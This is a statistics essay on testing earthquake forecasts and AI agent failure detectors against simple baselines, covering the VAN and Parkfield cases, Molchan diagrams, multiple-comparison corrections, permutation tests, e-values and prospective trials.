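The main objection to comparing a forecaster with a fixed rule is that the rule supplies no probability model. If the forecaster catches nine earthquakes and the rule catches seven, we can't tell whether the extra two came from skill or luck. Repeating the coin tosses gives a range of scores for the rule, but only for this one set of earthquakes. A critic can also adjust the rule's settings, such as 21 days and 50 km, until the rule matches the forecaster.

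Luen and Stark argue that there are too few large earthquakes to tell good probability models from bad ones, so p-values based on such models are not worth much. This is convincing when a method catches no more earthquakes than a one-line rule at the same level of alarm, because the method has then not shown that it adds anything, whichever model is right. If the method catches only slightly more, the analyst still needs some probability model. The exact McNemar test is one option, but it requires independent events and at least six that either the method or the rule caught but the other missed.

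### Electrical signals in Greece

The longest dispute of this kind concerns VAN, a method named after the Greek scientists Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos. They recorded electrical signals in the ground and used them to predict the location, magnitude and approximate time of earthquakes. In 1996 *Geophysical Research Letters* published a debate about whether their predictions from 1987 to 1989 had done better than chance.

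In *VAN earthquake predictions*, Kagan (1996) examined 28 predictions of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. Kagan counted a success if an earthquake followed within 100 km, within 11 or 22 days depending on the type of signal, and within 0.7 of the predicted magnitude. Seven of the 36 eligible earthquakes in a Greek catalogue qualified. With shuffled dates, an average of 3.26 qualified, and seven or more did so 3.6% of the time, so the method formally passed the test.

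Kagan then raised an alarm after each of the 46 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the same catalogue. Larger earthquakes triggered alarms that covered a larger area and lasted longer. This rule also had seven successes, against an average of 2.20 with shuffled dates, and needed no electrical equipment. Kagan reached seven only after trying different values for two settings, which weakens the comparison. But the VAN rules had at least six settings and had changed after the results were known.

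The clustering rule probably did so well because four of VAN's seven earthquakes struck within 20 km of one another between 18 May and 6 June 1988. Under Kagan's rule, the magnitude 5.8 earthquake of 18 May would have triggered an alarm of about 53 days, long enough to cover the other three. VAN issued a prediction for that area on 15 May, and another for the same point on 30 May, after the first two earthquakes. The 15 May prediction is better evidence for VAN than the later one, because it came before any of the four earthquakes.

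Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996), in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog*, reached a more favourable result. They compared the share of VAN's predictions that came true with the share for random draws based on the locations and sizes of Greek earthquakes from 1960 to 1985. VAN's predictions came true within 22 days 67.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the random draws. At most 0.06% of the draws did as well as VAN. Aceves and colleagues concluded that the method was formally significant. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method"*, welcomed this as agreeing with earlier favourable tests.

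The two sides counted successes differently. A rate of 67.9% corresponds to 19 of 28 predictions, but Kagan's seven earthquakes fulfilled only five. VAN's proponents counted 25 successful correlations. In a second reply, to the statistician Philip Stark, Varotsos and Lazaridou said that they had published most of their tolerance limits a year before the test period and had extended the time limit afterwards in only two of the 25 cases.

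Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, judged the matter inconclusive because each evaluator had to make subjective decisions about what VAN was claiming. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, was more critical, arguing that a method without statistical proof should at least be physically plausible, for example by showing that its signals are related to stress in the rock, and that VAN met none of the criteria.

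Kagan's comparison is stronger evidence against VAN than the comparison with random draws from a map of past earthquakes, because those draws ignore clustering in time. VAN's record did not show that the signals added anything to knowing that an earthquake had just happened. This doesn't prove that the signals were meaningless, and Kagan allowed that they might be weakly connected to earthquakes.

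### Why removing aftershocks does not settle it

An obvious repair is to delete the aftershocks, so that a test based on random timing applies to what is left. Seismologists call this *declustering*. Both Kagan and Aceves and colleagues tried it, and both found that the result depended on how they did it:

| Test of VAN | Successes | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan, all earthquakes | 7 earthquakes | 3.26 | 3.6% |
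| Kagan, short aftershock period | 6 earthquakes | 2.5 | 3.3% |
| Kagan, long aftershock period | 3 earthquakes | 2.1 | 35% |
| Aceves and colleagues, all earthquakes | 67.9% of predictions | 37.2% | 0.06% |
| Aceves and colleagues, aftershocks removed | 66.7% of predictions | not given | under 0.1% |
| Aceves and colleagues, another aftershock model | 48.0% of predictions | not given | 8% |

Kagan uses two versions of the rule for deciding which earthquakes count as aftershocks. After a magnitude 5 earthquake, one version counts those within about 3 days and the other those within about 15. Both are defensible, but VAN's predictions are statistically significant under only one of them.

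No measurement can decide between methods of separating mainshocks from aftershocks. *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks* (2020) points out that earthquakes don't come labelled as either, and that the physical process of triggering is unknown. Checking that the earthquakes left after removing aftershocks occur at random times is not enough, because an analyst can make the timing look more random by removing too many earthquakes.

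Declustering may not produce random timing. Deleting every smaller earthquake near a larger one forces a minimum gap between those that remain, so they are spaced more evenly than random events would be. According to Luen's thesis, claims of randomness in declustered catalogues relied on weak tests, and better tests reject randomness.

Grouping agent failures into incidents involves a similar choice, but an operator can often find out which failures share a cause. For example, an expired password leaves an error message in every run it stopped, whereas seismologists have no such record of what triggered an earthquake.

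### The Molchan diagram

Recall alone isn't enough to judge whether alarms are useful, since a permanent alarm catches every earthquake. Seismologists therefore plot the *miss rate* against the share of time and space under alarm. They call this plot an error diagram or *Molchan diagram*, after George Molchan.

The invented fleet can be plotted with the share of runs under alarm on the horizontal axis and the share of failed runs missed on the vertical axis. A detector that never raises an alarm is at the top left (0% under alarm, 100% missed), and one that always raises an alarm is at the bottom right (100% under alarm, 0% missed). Random alarms fall on the straight line between these corners, and useful detectors fall below it. The fleet's detector raises alarms in 516 of 50,000 runs (1.03%) and misses four of 20 failures (20%), so its point is near the left edge, four-fifths of the way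 down. Random alarms in the same number of runs would miss about 99% of the failures.

*Probability gain* is recall divided by the share under alarm. For the fleet it is 80% / 1.03%, or about 78. When the share is measured by run, the gain equals precision divided by the base rate, so a run with an alarm is about 78 times as likely to fail as an average run.

The diagram closely resembles the curve behind AUROC, as Molchan and Keilis-Borok explain in *Earthquake Prediction* (2008). That curve uses the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, while the Molchan diagram uses the share of all runs. When failures are rare, the two shares are almost equal, at 1.00% and 1.03% in the fleet.

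A method can have a very high probability gain and still catch few events. *ANADEF* (2026), which presents an earthquake alarm, warns that dividing by a tiny alarm share can inflate the gain enormously when events are few. Luen and Stark's rule had a gain of about 117 but caught only 4.2% of the earthquakes, with alarms covering 0.036% of the planet and study period.

The gain also depends on how the analyst measures space. That figure gives a square kilometre of quiet ocean floor the same weight as one on an active fault. The shuffled catalogues keep the real locations, and the same alarms caught up to 48 earthquakes in them. The 85 successes are a gain of only 1.8 over that maximum. *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008) examines how to combine alarms from different areas in one diagram by weighting each area.

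In *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, Zechar and Jordan (2008) used the diagram to compare forecasts with a reference model instead of with chance. Their *area skill score* is the area above the curve, which is 1 for perfect alarms and 0.5 on average for random ones. They applied it to a ten-year test of forecasts of Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, with a smoothed map of past earthquakes as the reference. Neither a pattern-recognition method nor the US Geological Survey's national seismic hazard map did significantly better than the reference.

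### Two parameters against 13,451

Weak comparisons also make complex models look better than they are. In a 2018 *Nature* paper, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues used a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur. The network had 13,451 adjustable parameters and used 12 measures of how a large earthquake had changed the stress in the surrounding rock. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the classical stress formula.

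Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, fitted a two-parameter logistic regression to one of several simple stress measures. It matched the network's AUROC of 0.85 and precision of 5.4%. Most of the team that built the network had reported about 0.85 for these simple measures a year before the network appeared. The network looked like an advance because the team compared it with a formula already known to do worse.

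Mignan and Broccardo then replaced the stress estimates with two quantities that are easier to measure. One was *r*, the distance in metres from the part of the fault that broke, and the other was *d*, the average distance in metres that the two sides slipped:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*]))

This gave an AUROC of 0.86. The score falls to 0.5 at about 24 km from the fault when the slip is one metre, and at about 49 km when it is four metres. The model predicts aftershocks near the fault, and farther out when the earthquake was larger. The training data held as many places with aftershocks as without, so the scores are not real probabilities, and only 5.4% of the places scoring above 0.5 had aftershocks.

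Neural networks may still be useful for predicting aftershocks despite this result, and Mignan and Broccardo expected them to contribute to seismology. But later comparisons have also favoured simple models. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, 2024) compared five neural models with ETAS, and none did better. Alim's network lost about half of its lead over the linear model once that model had a constant for each cell.

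Many earthquake-forecasting studies would not have shown whether a simple rule did as well as their model. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 141 papers that used AI to forecast earthquakes. Only 66.9% compared their model with any baseline, and most of those used another machine-learning model or random timing.

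### An alarm after every failure

An automatic alarm for agents would flag the next runs of any task that has just failed. The fleet has 20 failures in 12 incidents, so eight are repeats of an earlier failure. Suppose each failure puts the next 20 runs of its task under alarm and all eight repeats fall within those runs. The rule covers at most 400 runs (0.8%) and catches eight of 20 failures (40%), a probability gain of at least 50. The chance that random alarms would do as well is less than one in 100 billion, even though the rule uses nothing the agents write.

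The fleet's detector does better than the rule, catching 16 failures with 516 alarms. Only eight failures are repeats, so at least eight of the 16 are the first in their incident, which the rule can never catch. A detector that caught only the eight repeats would have the same tiny p-value as the rule but add nothing to it. Evaluators can check for this by reporting recall separately for first failures.

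The rule is far stronger on benchmarks, where the same tasks fail again and again. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents in four combinations of model and software. The intraclass correlation between attempts at the same task was between 0.71 and 0.82. If *f* is the overall failure rate, the chance that an attempt fails after another attempt at the same task has failed is

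*f* + ICC × (1 − *f*)

In the largest of the four collections, about 52% of runs fail and the ICC is 0.80, so a run has a 90% chance of failing if the previous attempt failed and an 11% chance if it succeeded. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the previous attempt failed would therefore have a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an AUROC of about 0.90, which is within the usual range of published detectors.

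In the fleet, an ICC of only 0.02 would be enough to produce a 2% failure rate among runs under alarm, as in the example above. The rule works only if each failure is known before the next attempt starts. It is useless if a hundred agents begin the same task at once, or if a failure is discovered only when the customer complains a week later.

### Run length alone

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs took 22 to 74 more steps on average, depending on the agent.

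Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how well length alone identifies failures in 660 customer-service runs, most of which had failed without any error message. Their own detector measures how far the model's activations are from those in successful runs. The scores are for finished runs:

| Method | AUROC, all runs | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
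|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Counting steps identified failed runs much better than asking a language model did. The activation-based score did better than both, but its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679 after Naagarajan and Streif removed the part that transcript length could explain. That is still above the 0.5 expected by chance.

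Run length is also an unreliable predictor of failure. Failed runs had longer transcripts on airline tasks and slightly shorter ones on retail tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents on 416 tasks that some solved and others didn't, and found that the successful agents took more steps on the same task. Harder tasks make every agent's runs longer, so long runs fail more often overall, even though taking more steps may help on a given task.

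Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far. Across all tasks, it beat the best activation probe by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC. When they compared attempts by the same agent at the same task, the baseline's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

A fair test of an early-warning detector compares it with a rule that uses only the run's length so far. The simplest such rule is a time limit, such as an alarm on every run that reaches step 60. The analyst can choose the limit so that it flags as many successful runs as the detector does.

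Some detectors also identify the step at fault, and a rule that uses only a step's position can do well at that too. Always choosing the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures in Naagarajan and Streif's data. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and the labelling convention placed the error at the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive error in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule was near chance.

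### Each task's past failure rate

The strongest simple comparison on benchmarks is the task's own history. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested it on 6,727 runs by 17 models. For each run they calculated how often the same model had failed in its other attempts at the same task:

| What the predictor uses | AUROC, all runs |
|---|---|
| The task's difficulty rating and subject | 0.826 |
| Failure rate of the model's other attempts at the task | 0.894 |
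| The complete current run | 0.726 |
| Both the failure rate and the current run | 0.923 |

Reading the whole run added 0.029 to the score from the history alone. Srinivasan and colleagues found an even smaller gain for early warning. They used each task's success rate in half of its attempts to predict the outcomes of the other half, with an AUROC of 0.97. Adding what the agent had done in its first 5,000 tokens left the AUROC at 0.97.

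As in the earlier example of two programming tasks, history scores only 0.50 when comparing attempts at the same task. Early detectors have done little better. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task after 20,000 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.50, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.51. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the released EarlyEval system on coding runs, it scored between 0.45 and 0.52 on this comparison during the first five steps.

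There are exceptions. Among the 17 models, the AUROC for comparing attempts at the same task was 0.83 for the weakest but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in more visible ways, though the models also differ in other respects.

Past failure rates are less useful where failures are rare. If the fleet's 50,000 runs cover 500 tasks, at most 20 tasks have ever failed, and the other 480 or more have a past rate of zero. A new task has no history, so for unfamiliar tasks Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could use only the problem's text and the name of its code repository, which gave an AUROC of about 0.6. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 on new tasks is more useful than one with an AUROC of 0.9 on tasks with a long record.

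### Doing nothing

A detector that triggers an action also has to beat taking no action. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to work out what would have happened if a detector had stopped the lower-scoring half of the runs after 20,000 tokens and started each task again. Each task had a total budget of 75,000 tokens. They compared this with restarting the same number of runs at random and with letting every run continue:

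| Software and model | Solved without restarts | Solved with detector restarts | Solved with random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

With Qwen3.5, the detector did significantly better than random restarts, by up to two percentage points. An analyst who compared it only with chance could have recommended it, but the agents solved seven to eight points more when left alone. Nearly all of the gain over random restarts came from interrupting fewer runs on easy tasks, which would probably have succeeded. Choosing between attempts at the same task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

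These figures cover only solved tasks and tokens, so they don't apply to a detector meant to prevent damage. That kind of detector should be compared with the simple rule of asking a person to approve every deletion or payment. The rule requires no prediction, and it would have stopped the PocketOS agent if the person had refused. A detector is worth having if it prevents nearly as much damage as the rule with far fewer interruptions.

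## Choosing the best of many detectors

A developer rarely tests just one detector. Five prompts, five layers of the model and four horizons make 100 combinations, and different seeds and features add more. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), which trains small probes to classify text, tried about 100 configurations per dataset, which would take far too much compute with large models. Comparing many detectors is sensible, but if the developer keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is due to luck.

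### The best of 100 worthless detectors

Suppose a developer tests 100 detectors that score runs at random on the fleet's 12 incidents, with one run representing each incident. A detector's AUROC is the share of successful runs that an incident's run outranks, averaged over the 12 incidents. With random scores, each incident's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 1/√12, or 0.289. The AUROC averages 12 of these shares, so its standard deviation is 0.289/√12, or 0.083.

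Each detector's AUROC is 0.50 on average. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the 100 averages

0.50 + 2.5 × 0.083 = 0.71

The best of ten would average 0.63, and the best of 1,000 about 0.76. With 120 incidents, the best of 100 would average only 0.57.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an AUROC above about 0.64 is significant. About five of the 100 worthless detectors will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%.

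These figures apply only if the detectors' chance errors are independent, but detectors that use neighbouring layers or similar prompts tend to rank runs similarly. If every pair of AUROCs has a correlation of *r*, the best detector's average lead over 0.50 is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). The best of 100 then averages 0.65 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.57 at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of the 100 still reaches about 0.70 by chance in one test out of 20, and most of the others also score well in that test, so their high scores don't independently confirm the best detector's result.

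In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,089 locations inside a language model for ones where the arrangement of demographic groups matched differences in their survey answers. Most of the locations were attention heads, small components that move information between words. After Robbani shuffled the groups' labels, the best head's correlation with the survey still reached 0.34 to 0.46 in the highest-scoring 5% of shuffles, depending on the kind of group. For groups defined by race and religion, the best real result was 0.45, only just better than noise.

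### Why the winner's score falls

On new data, the best of 100 worthless detectors will have an AUROC of 0.50 on average. If the candidates differ in quality, the winner's score usually falls only part of the way. Call the standard deviation of the detectors' true AUROCs τ and that of the random error σ. If both follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the best estimate of a detector's true AUROC is

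average of all detectors + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (its score − average of all detectors)

Suppose 20 detectors have true AUROCs that average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Testing them on 12 incidents adds a standard error of about 0.085. The best of the 20 will score about 0.88 on average, but its true AUROC will be about 0.75. Choosing it is still worthwhile, because a detector picked at random would average 0.70, but it is a mistake to report 0.88 as its quality.

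Robbani's results fell in the same way when he chose locations on one part of the data and scored them on another. The result for race and religion dropped from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The strongest result, for age and political party, dropped only from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Ruan and colleagues ran a much larger search, trying 46,656 combinations of settings for stopping doomed runs early. They chose the combination that saved the most text while letting a target share of would-be successes finish. On separate test runs, this combination missed the target in up to 12 of 20 repetitions. But the average share that finished was close to the target, so about half of the repetitions would be expected to miss from noise alone. The size of the search seems to have added little bias, perhaps because many of the combinations behaved alike.

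Requiring two percentage points above the target during the search reduced the misses to at most four in 20. It also reduced savings by about one point at a 90% target and about ten points at 95%. A formal guarantee comes from freezing the winning combination and testing it once on new runs. The exact binomial bound from that test is valid however many combinations the search tried.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

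When no new data are available, the developer can demand stronger evidence from each detector. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% level by the number of tests. *Holm's method* sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and divides 5% by the number of tests not yet passed, stopping at the first failure. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* gives the *k*th smallest of *m* p-values a limit of 5% × *k*/*m*, finds the last one within its limit, and accepts that detector and all those above it. With five detectors, the limits are:

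| Detector | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 1.2% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| C | 2.8% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| D | 4.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| E | 60% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Bonferroni accepts A, Holm accepts A and B, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts A, B and C.

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of accepting even one worthless detector at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm never accepts fewer detectors than Bonferroni, but the top detector must meet the same threshold under both, so Holm doesn't help a developer who wants only the winner. Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of the accepted detectors are worthless, and it requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. Its guarantee is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but not for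 choosing one detector to protect a production database.

With 12 incidents, these corrections are expensive. For one of 100 detectors to pass Bonferroni, its AUROC has to exceed about 0.77 instead of 0.64. The table gives the approximate chance that a useful detector passes:

| True AUROC | Tested alone | Tested as one of 100, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 56% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 40% |
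| 0.85 | Over 99% | 87% |

Showing that one of the 100 has better recall than an existing detector is almost impossible. The p-value from an exact McNemar test would have to be 0.05% or less. With 12 incidents, it is that low only if the new detector catches all 12 and the old one catches none.

The easiest way to avoid correcting for multiple comparisons is to decide beforehand which result counts. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has trained on benchmark questions, combines the layers into one statistic fixed in advance, so the test needs no correction across layers. For audits of several models or benchmarks, it recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

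### Shuffling labels and repeating the search

Bonferroni is too strict when the candidates resemble one another, because it makes no use of their correlation. A *permutation test of the maximum* does use it. The developer shuffles the failure labels, repeats the whole search, and records the best score. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real one) / (*B* + 1)

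*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this test to find the layer of a language model that best separates true statements from false ones. The best of 29 layers can look good by chance, so the test chooses the best layer again after every shuffle. None of the 200 shuffles matched the real result, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or 0.5%.

If the AUROCs of the 100 detectors have a correlation of 0.9, the best detector needs an AUROC above about 0.70 to pass this test, compared with 0.77 under Bonferroni. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 then has a 73% chance of passing instead of 40%. Each shuffle must apply to all the detectors at once to preserve the correlation.

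The shuffle must also keep related failures together. Suppose one expired password caused nine of the 20 failures, and a worthless detector gives those nine runs the same score. If the developer measures AUROC by run, the best of 100 such detectors averages about 0.66 when runs are shuffled individually, but about 0.78 when the nine labels move as a block. Individual shuffles would therefore make the real winner look far too impressive. The block should move to runs that could equally well have failed together, such as nine runs that used the same service on another morning. If some tasks are much harder than others, labels should move only between runs of the same task. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a study of protein models, shuffles labels only within each protein and uses the same shuffle at every layer.

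A label-shuffling test has to repeat the search for the best detector in every shuffle. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 40 people in which no method could predict anything. When the researcher chose the best of eight methods first and then shuffled the labels for that method alone, the test found a false effect in 24% of the simulations. When the choice was repeated in each shuffle, the rate was 4%. Each figure comes from only 25 to 30 simulations, so neither is precise, but the difference is in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

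Alve also applied the full test to phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had high depression scores. The AUROC was 0.636 and the p-value 17%. In a separate set of 55 people wearing motion sensors, 23 of them patients with depression, the AUROC was 0.928 and the p-value 0.5%. The test can therefore find a strong effect in a small study, but a result like the one for the students doesn't show whether there is an effect.

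The test corrects only for choices that the computer repeats on each shuffle. If the developer had already dropped a feature because it scored badly on the same incidents, the test does not correct for that choice.

### Nested cross-validation

*Nested cross-validation* estimates how well the selected detector will perform on new data. An outer loop sets aside part of the data, and an inner loop chooses the best detector using only the rest. The developer then scores that detector on the part set aside, and repeats the process until every part has been set aside. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) tested this method as a remedy for the bias that comes from tuning and scoring on the same data, using data with no real difference between the classes.

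Language-model researchers use this method too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides its questions into five parts. For each part, it uses only the other four to choose the probe's regularization strength from eight options.

With 12 incidents, four outer parts would each contain three incidents, and the inner loop would choose among 100 detectors using the other nine. It could easily choose a different detector each time, so the final score would describe the developer's method of choosing rather than any particular detector. The score would also remain uncertain because it would still be based on only 12 incidents. In Alve's simulations, which used nested cross-validation throughout, intervals from resampling people still indicated a false effect 10% to 17% of the time.

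### The case for no correction

In 1990 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that researchers should not routinely correct for multiple comparisons, because doing so reduces false leads but increases missed discoveries. Suppose five of the 100 detectors have a true AUROC of 0.75 and the other 95 are no better than chance. Without a correction, about five useful detectors and five useless ones pass. With a Bonferroni correction, only two useful ones pass and almost certainly no useless ones.

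The longer list is better if the next step is a quick test on new incidents, which can remove worthless detectors but can't recover useful ones that were already discarded. The shorter list is better if the company will rely on whichever detectors pass. In exploratory work, the developer can therefore reasonably report uncorrected results, provided the report includes all 100, because a reader who sees a single p-value of 1% can't tell whether it came from one attempt or from 100. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, which compared 124 variants of classifiers, firmly rejects reporting only the best result.

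### Checking after every incident

Retesting a detector as incidents accumulate also creates many chances of a lucky result. Suppose an operator compares two equally good detectors by applying the exact McNemar test after every incident on which they disagree, stopping at the first significant result. By the twelfth disagreement, the operator has a 7.1% chance of having declared a false winner, compared with 3.9% for a single test after 12 disagreements.

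The chance of a false positive grows as testing continues. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) repeatedly simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests was significant in 16.5% of the simulations, although each test used the 5% level.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes the researcher who led a well-known study of "power posing". She had checked the effect after about 25 participants, then after ten more, seven more and five more. She wrote that this had seemed like a way to save money at the time.

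One solution is to fix the number of incidents in advance and test once. Another is to use an *e-value*, a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a detector catches at most half of all incidents. The operator starts the e-value at 1, then multiplies it by 1.6 after each incident the detector catches and by 0.4 after each miss. If recall is 50%, the average factor is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, so the e-value doesn't grow on average.

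Under those conditions, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check after every incident and stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units. Seven catches in a row would be enough, since 1.6⁷ is 26.8.

The drawback is lower power. If the detector catches ten of 12 incidents, the e-value ends at 1.6¹⁰ × 0.4² = 17.6, just short of 20, while a single test planned for 12 incidents would give a p-value of 1.9%. The e-value might have passed 20 earlier if the misses had come late. In the coin simulation, the e-value gave a false result in 3.1% of cases.

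Checking a single run after every step raises the same problem. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns the scores from any detector into an approximate e-value and updates it after each step. The approximation matters because Ville's inequality applies only if the odds used for the bets are right. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, a method based directly on the inequality had a false-positive rate of 41% when the limit was 40%. *E-valuator* instead sets the threshold from the highest values in successful runs, which gave a false-positive rate of 31% and a recall of 78%. A 40% limit is far too loose for a fleet with 49,980 successful runs, but the method also works with stricter limits if there are enough successful runs for calibration.

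### Predictions that can fail

All the corrections above depend on the developer honestly reporting what they tried. Testing a detector on future incidents avoids this problem, because the developer could not have used them to choose it. The developer only has to fix the detector and the rules for judging it before those incidents occur.

Those rules need to be very detailed. In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, Jackson gives an example that specifies the magnitude, depth, latitude, longitude and time of a predicted earthquake. It also names the catalogues that will be used to settle each measurement and the date of the version to use. He also wants researchers to fix in advance when the test ends and how the forecast may change after each earthquake. Yet even if his example prediction came true, it would prove little, because it only requires at least one earthquake of magnitude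 6 in a year across a region that includes all of California. Such earthquakes occur there about 1.5 times a year, so the prediction has a 78% chance of coming true by luck.

For on/off alarms, Jackson requires a measurable rule for raising the alarm, a measurable description of the predicted event, a record of all alarms, and complete lists of predicted and missed events. For an agent detector, that means recording the frozen code and threshold, the prediction horizon, the definition of a failure, the rule for grouping failures into incidents, and every alarm.

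One of Jackson's tests also shows how often a small trial will be inconclusive. The test rejects a hypothesis if the observed number of successes would be too unlikely were the hypothesis true. Suppose a developer says that a detector catches 80% of incidents, and a sceptic says 50%. With 12 new incidents, the test would reject the sceptic's figure at the 5% level if the detector caught ten or more, and the developer's if it caught six or fewer. With seven, eight or nine catches, it would reject neither, which would happen 42% of the time if the developer is right.

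### The earthquake expected at Parkfield

The best-known American earthquake prediction concerned Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there roughly every 22 years since 1857. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) predicted another before 1993, and scientists installed instruments to record its approach. The US Geological Survey describes the prediction as unusual for its precision and its 95% confidence.

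No such earthquake came in time. Jackson points out that even if one had, it would not have been enough to reject random timing. If earthquakes struck Parkfield at random once every 22 years on average, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − exp(−10/22), or 37%. A success would therefore have raised the odds in favour of the prediction only 2.6-fold (95% / 37%).

Jackson also thinks a failure supports only weak conclusions, since few scientists abandon a theory after one. Most of those involved at Parkfield adjusted their parameters instead. But on the stated probabilities, the failure was strong evidence against the prediction. Failure had a 5% chance if the prediction was right and a 63% chance if earthquakes were random, so it lowered the odds favouring the prediction over randomness about 13-fold.

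A magnitude 6 earthquake struck near Parkfield in 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it did not vindicate the prediction, because it was late, differed in character from the predicted earthquake, and was to be expected under a simple null hypothesis. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, report that it had no obvious precursors, even though instruments were already in place to record it.

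### A decade of daily forecasts

A single prediction is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts, so seismologists set up the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs many forecasting models automatically and compares their forecasts with later earthquakes. In *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) published more than 50,000 daily forecasts for California from August 2007 to August 2018. The researchers who built the models could not adjust a forecast after seeing the earthquakes.

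*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* compared 27 models with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About 95% of the models were consistent with the earthquakes' magnitudes and two-thirds with their locations, but only a quarter with their number. Newer models did better than the others, which suggests that forecasting improved.

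*Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* tested 16 models that each combined a standard map of expected earthquakes with other information. Some had done significantly better than the map alone on past data, but none did on 40 earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. A sample of 40 could miss a small advantage, so the combined models may still be slightly better, but this test gives no reason to prefer them.

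Even this long programme recorded few large earthquakes. In the supplement to the 27-model study, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compare forecasts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more over two periods, one of three and a half years with seven such earthquakes and one of almost two years with six. The models' measured advantage over the standard map fluctuated sharply early in each period. System failures also permanently destroyed some forecasts, which is a risk for any long trial.

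Developers who don't want to publish their predictions immediately can still prove when they made them. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, digitally authenticate their forecasts of an undersea volcano's eruptions. A company could do the same by publishing a digital fingerprint of its frozen detector and test plan, without revealing either.

### How long a silent trial takes

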